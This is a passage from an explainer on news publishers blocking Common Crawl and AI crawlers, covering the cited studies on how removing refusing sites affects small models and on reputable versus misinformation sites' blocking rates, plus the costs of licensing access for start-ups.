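Publishers have a stronger case against Common Crawl, because AI developers openly use its archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that filtered versions of the archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 48% of the reputable news sites they studied disallowed Common Crawl's crawler by May 2025, almost as many as disallowed GPTBot.

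On June 3, 2026, the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter on behalf of the Associated Press, the *New York Times*, Bloomberg and three other news organizations. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the trade body demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping protected content and remove what it already had.

Common Crawl had answered similar criticism the previous November. Its director, Skrenta (2025), wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that its crawler obeys robots.txt and doesn't log in to sites or evade restrictions. After a removal request, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. But its published archive files still contain the pages, because editing those files would break their integrity. Another trade body, the News/Media Alliance, complained that some members' articles were still there more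 than two and a half years after the members had requested removal, according to Playwire's *Common Crawl Is an AI Training Pipeline*.

Blocking Common Crawl also affects people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Skrenta says tens of thousands of academic papers and public-interest projects have relied on the archive, including work on misinformation and public health. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable terms of access, repeats a warning that publishers reacting to commercial training crawlers also block archives and researchers. Better labels for crawlers wouldn't solve this, because publishers can already admit Common Crawl by name, but linguists and AI companies then download the same files.

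### Research crawlers and other tools

An allowlist affects more programs than a rule against one crawler. Under a policy like Reuters' or *Time*'s, a program that checks pages for accessibility problems or malicious code needs the publisher's approval, just as an unknown AI crawler does. Publishers can also block useful tools by accident, as People Inc. did when its switch to blocking bots at the server briefly broke its email syndication. Screen readers are less likely to be blocked because they run in the user's own browser, though a CAPTCHA may still hinder the user.

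Some sites have refused researchers who study blocking. Mehri and colleagues sent one request to each of 600 startup sites, under a name that identified the research, and seven sites returned errors that may have come from a firewall. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues reached 3,299 reputable news sites in one crawl. When they later sent simpler requests that looked less like a person's browser, only 2,877 of those sites returned a normal page, a drop of 13%. Some of the sites that failed the second time may have been down, and the first crawl had more chances to succeed because it tried each site several times from different countries. The share that refused the researchers is therefore probably below 13%.

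The Archive's restrictions have also affected research on AI. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) used the Archive to trace when large sites began to refuse AI crawlers, but had to leave out the *Guardian* because they couldn't get its old robots.txt files through the Archive's API.

### Training with and without the sites that refuse

That paper's main experiment tested what an AI model loses if its developer respects websites' refusals. Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational text drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every document whose site disallowed AI training crawlers as of January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when Common Crawl copied it. This removed 8% of the tokens.

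Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a larger overlap, but they checked seven months later and sampled only the million most visited sites, which block more often. In their sample, more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that were closed to Common Crawl by August 2025.

Fan and colleagues then trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so they were very small by current standards. The third model's training data also left out 1,158 news publishers, to simulate a refusal by the whole industry.

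| Training text | Average of ten tests | MMLU (general knowledge) | WinoGrande (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 |
| Without sites that refuse | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

Removing the sites made almost no difference to the averages. The second model's small lead over the first comes entirely from WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50. Without that test, the first model leads by 0.3 points. On another test, with five choices per question, both models scored about 20, no better than guessing. A difference that would matter in a larger model may not show up in models this weak.

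On more specific tests, the model trained without the refusing sites did do worse. It was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it. In a longer experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites, then continued training it with or without text from medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network. Adding the medical text raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter version of the experiment, the biomedical research score fell slightly and the health and science score rose by less than a point, so the evidence that losing medical sites hurts a model is suggestive but not strong.

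The losses were small partly because other sites republish the same text. The share of documents containing a passage of 50 matching tokens from the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after the filtering. Much of a newspaper's reporting may therefore still end up in a training set even if the newspaper refuses crawlers on its own site.

A small developer can apparently respect robots.txt and still train a model with about the same general knowledge as one trained without those limits, at least at the model size tested and with the sites that blocked crawlers in early 2025. Fan and colleagues leave open whether this holds for larger models, which memorize more of their training data. Their experiment also provides little evidence about answers to questions on this week's news, which an assistant has to look up.

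### Reliable sites refuse more often

If reliable sites refuse access and unreliable ones don't, AI systems could end up with worse material. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked the reputable news sites described earlier and 710 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low for credibility and factual accuracy. These are their main results from 2025.

| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
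|---|---|---|
| Sites still operating | 3,299 | 672 |
| Disallow at least one AI crawler, among sites with a robots.txt file | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Refuse ClaudeBot at the server | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Refuse Anthropic-AI, an older crawler name, at the server | 18.0% | 10.2% |

The two groups differed widely in robots.txt, but they refused ClaudeBot at the server about equally often. The misinformation sites may simply be using security services that block such bots, since only one site that refused both Anthropic crawlers at the server also disallowed them in robots.txt. The difference in robots.txt matters most for crawlers that obey the file.

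Misinformation sites are less popular on average, and popular sites block more, but this doesn't explain the gap, which remained when the researchers compared sites of similar rank below roughly the top 10,000. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern with somewhat different categories. Of outlets with high factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low factual reporting. Politically neutral outlets blocked it much more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

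Misinformation sites made up 17% of the operating sites in the first study. If every site that disallows at least one AI crawler refused the same crawler, misinformation sites would make up 31% of the sites that crawler could still read. But the sample isn't representative of the web, and AI developers don't weight all readable sites equally.

### Whether AI answers get worse

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues make no claim about how models behave. What they measured would lead to worse answers only if the mix of training text changed, the change affected the model, and the assistant failed to correct for it by looking up better sources.

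There is some evidence that the mix of text has changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared text from 2020 and 2025 in FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share of strongly partisan content rose. Sites' refusals to admit crawlers may have contributed, but the comparison begins three years before sites could block GPTBot by name. The text hasn't become worse in every respect, since the share of FineWeb that counts as educational grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% after.

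The effect on models is less clear. Fan and colleagues' finding about altered claims suggests harm, because a model that is easier to mislead may repeat more falsehoods. But their model trained without any news publishers' content did no worse on questions about political claims, where such harm might be expected. Both results come from models smaller than those behind current assistants.

Assistants can also choose good sources when they answer. *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed* reports that ChatGPT relied most on the *Guardian*, Reuters and the *Independent* in IPPR's study, but the broadcaster GB News appeared in 3% of its answers and the BBC in none. At present, the more likely harm from blocking is a narrower choice of reliable sources. A rise in false answers is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by asking an assistant the same questions twice, once with all news sites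 available to its search tool and once without the sites that block it.

### Whether paying for access favours rich companies

A large AI company can spread the cost of negotiating over many answers. Suppose each contract takes $40,000 of lawyers' and managers' time, before any payment to the publisher. A company that uses the publisher's articles in 40 million answers spends a tenth of a cent per answer on the negotiation. A start-up that uses them in 40,000 answers spends $1. Contracts with 50 publishers would cost either company $2 million, which could be most of the start-up's money.

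Exclusive contracts would make this worse, because a start-up couldn't buy access at any price. Some newspapers with licences admit OpenAI's crawlers and block those of its competitors. This has the same immediate effect as exclusivity, but it doesn't show that the contracts forbid other deals. The Associated Press has worked with both OpenAI and Google, so at least some agreements leave publishers free to sell again.

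Older companies also collected many pages before the sites closed. A newcomer can still download public collections such as FineWeb-Edu, which contain some of the same pages, but it can't get private copies or crawl what it missed. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that this disadvantage is small for general knowledge and perhaps larger in medicine. It should matter more for search, because old copies don't cover new events.

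Metered prices could remove much of the cost of negotiating. With a scheme like Cloudflare's pay per crawl, a start-up that needs 5,000 pages at one cent each would pay $50 without hiring lawyers. Shared marketplaces could extend this to thousands of small publishers that no large AI company would bother to negotiate with. The named partners in Cloudflare's newer trials are small companies, which fits this argument, but a few early buyers are not enough evidence that the market will stay open to others.

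Metering helps less with training, which needs far more pages. A billion pages would cost $1 million at a tenth of a cent each and $10 million at one cent each. A large company might negotiate a flat fee and pay much less per page. Publishers can also refuse to sell to a particular crawler, so a posted price doesn't guarantee a start-up access.

Supporters of payment also argue that free access would eventually leave everyone with less to read, because assistants and archives can't include investigations that newspapers couldn't afford to do. IPPR says AI is already beginning to erode the incentives to produce news. Clicks fall when AI answers appear, which supports the first step of the argument, but a decline in reporting is still a prediction, as is the hope that payments from AI companies would prevent it. The argument is also a much weaker reason to block the Internet Archive, which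 doesn't sell AI answers, unless AI companies are using it to avoid paying.
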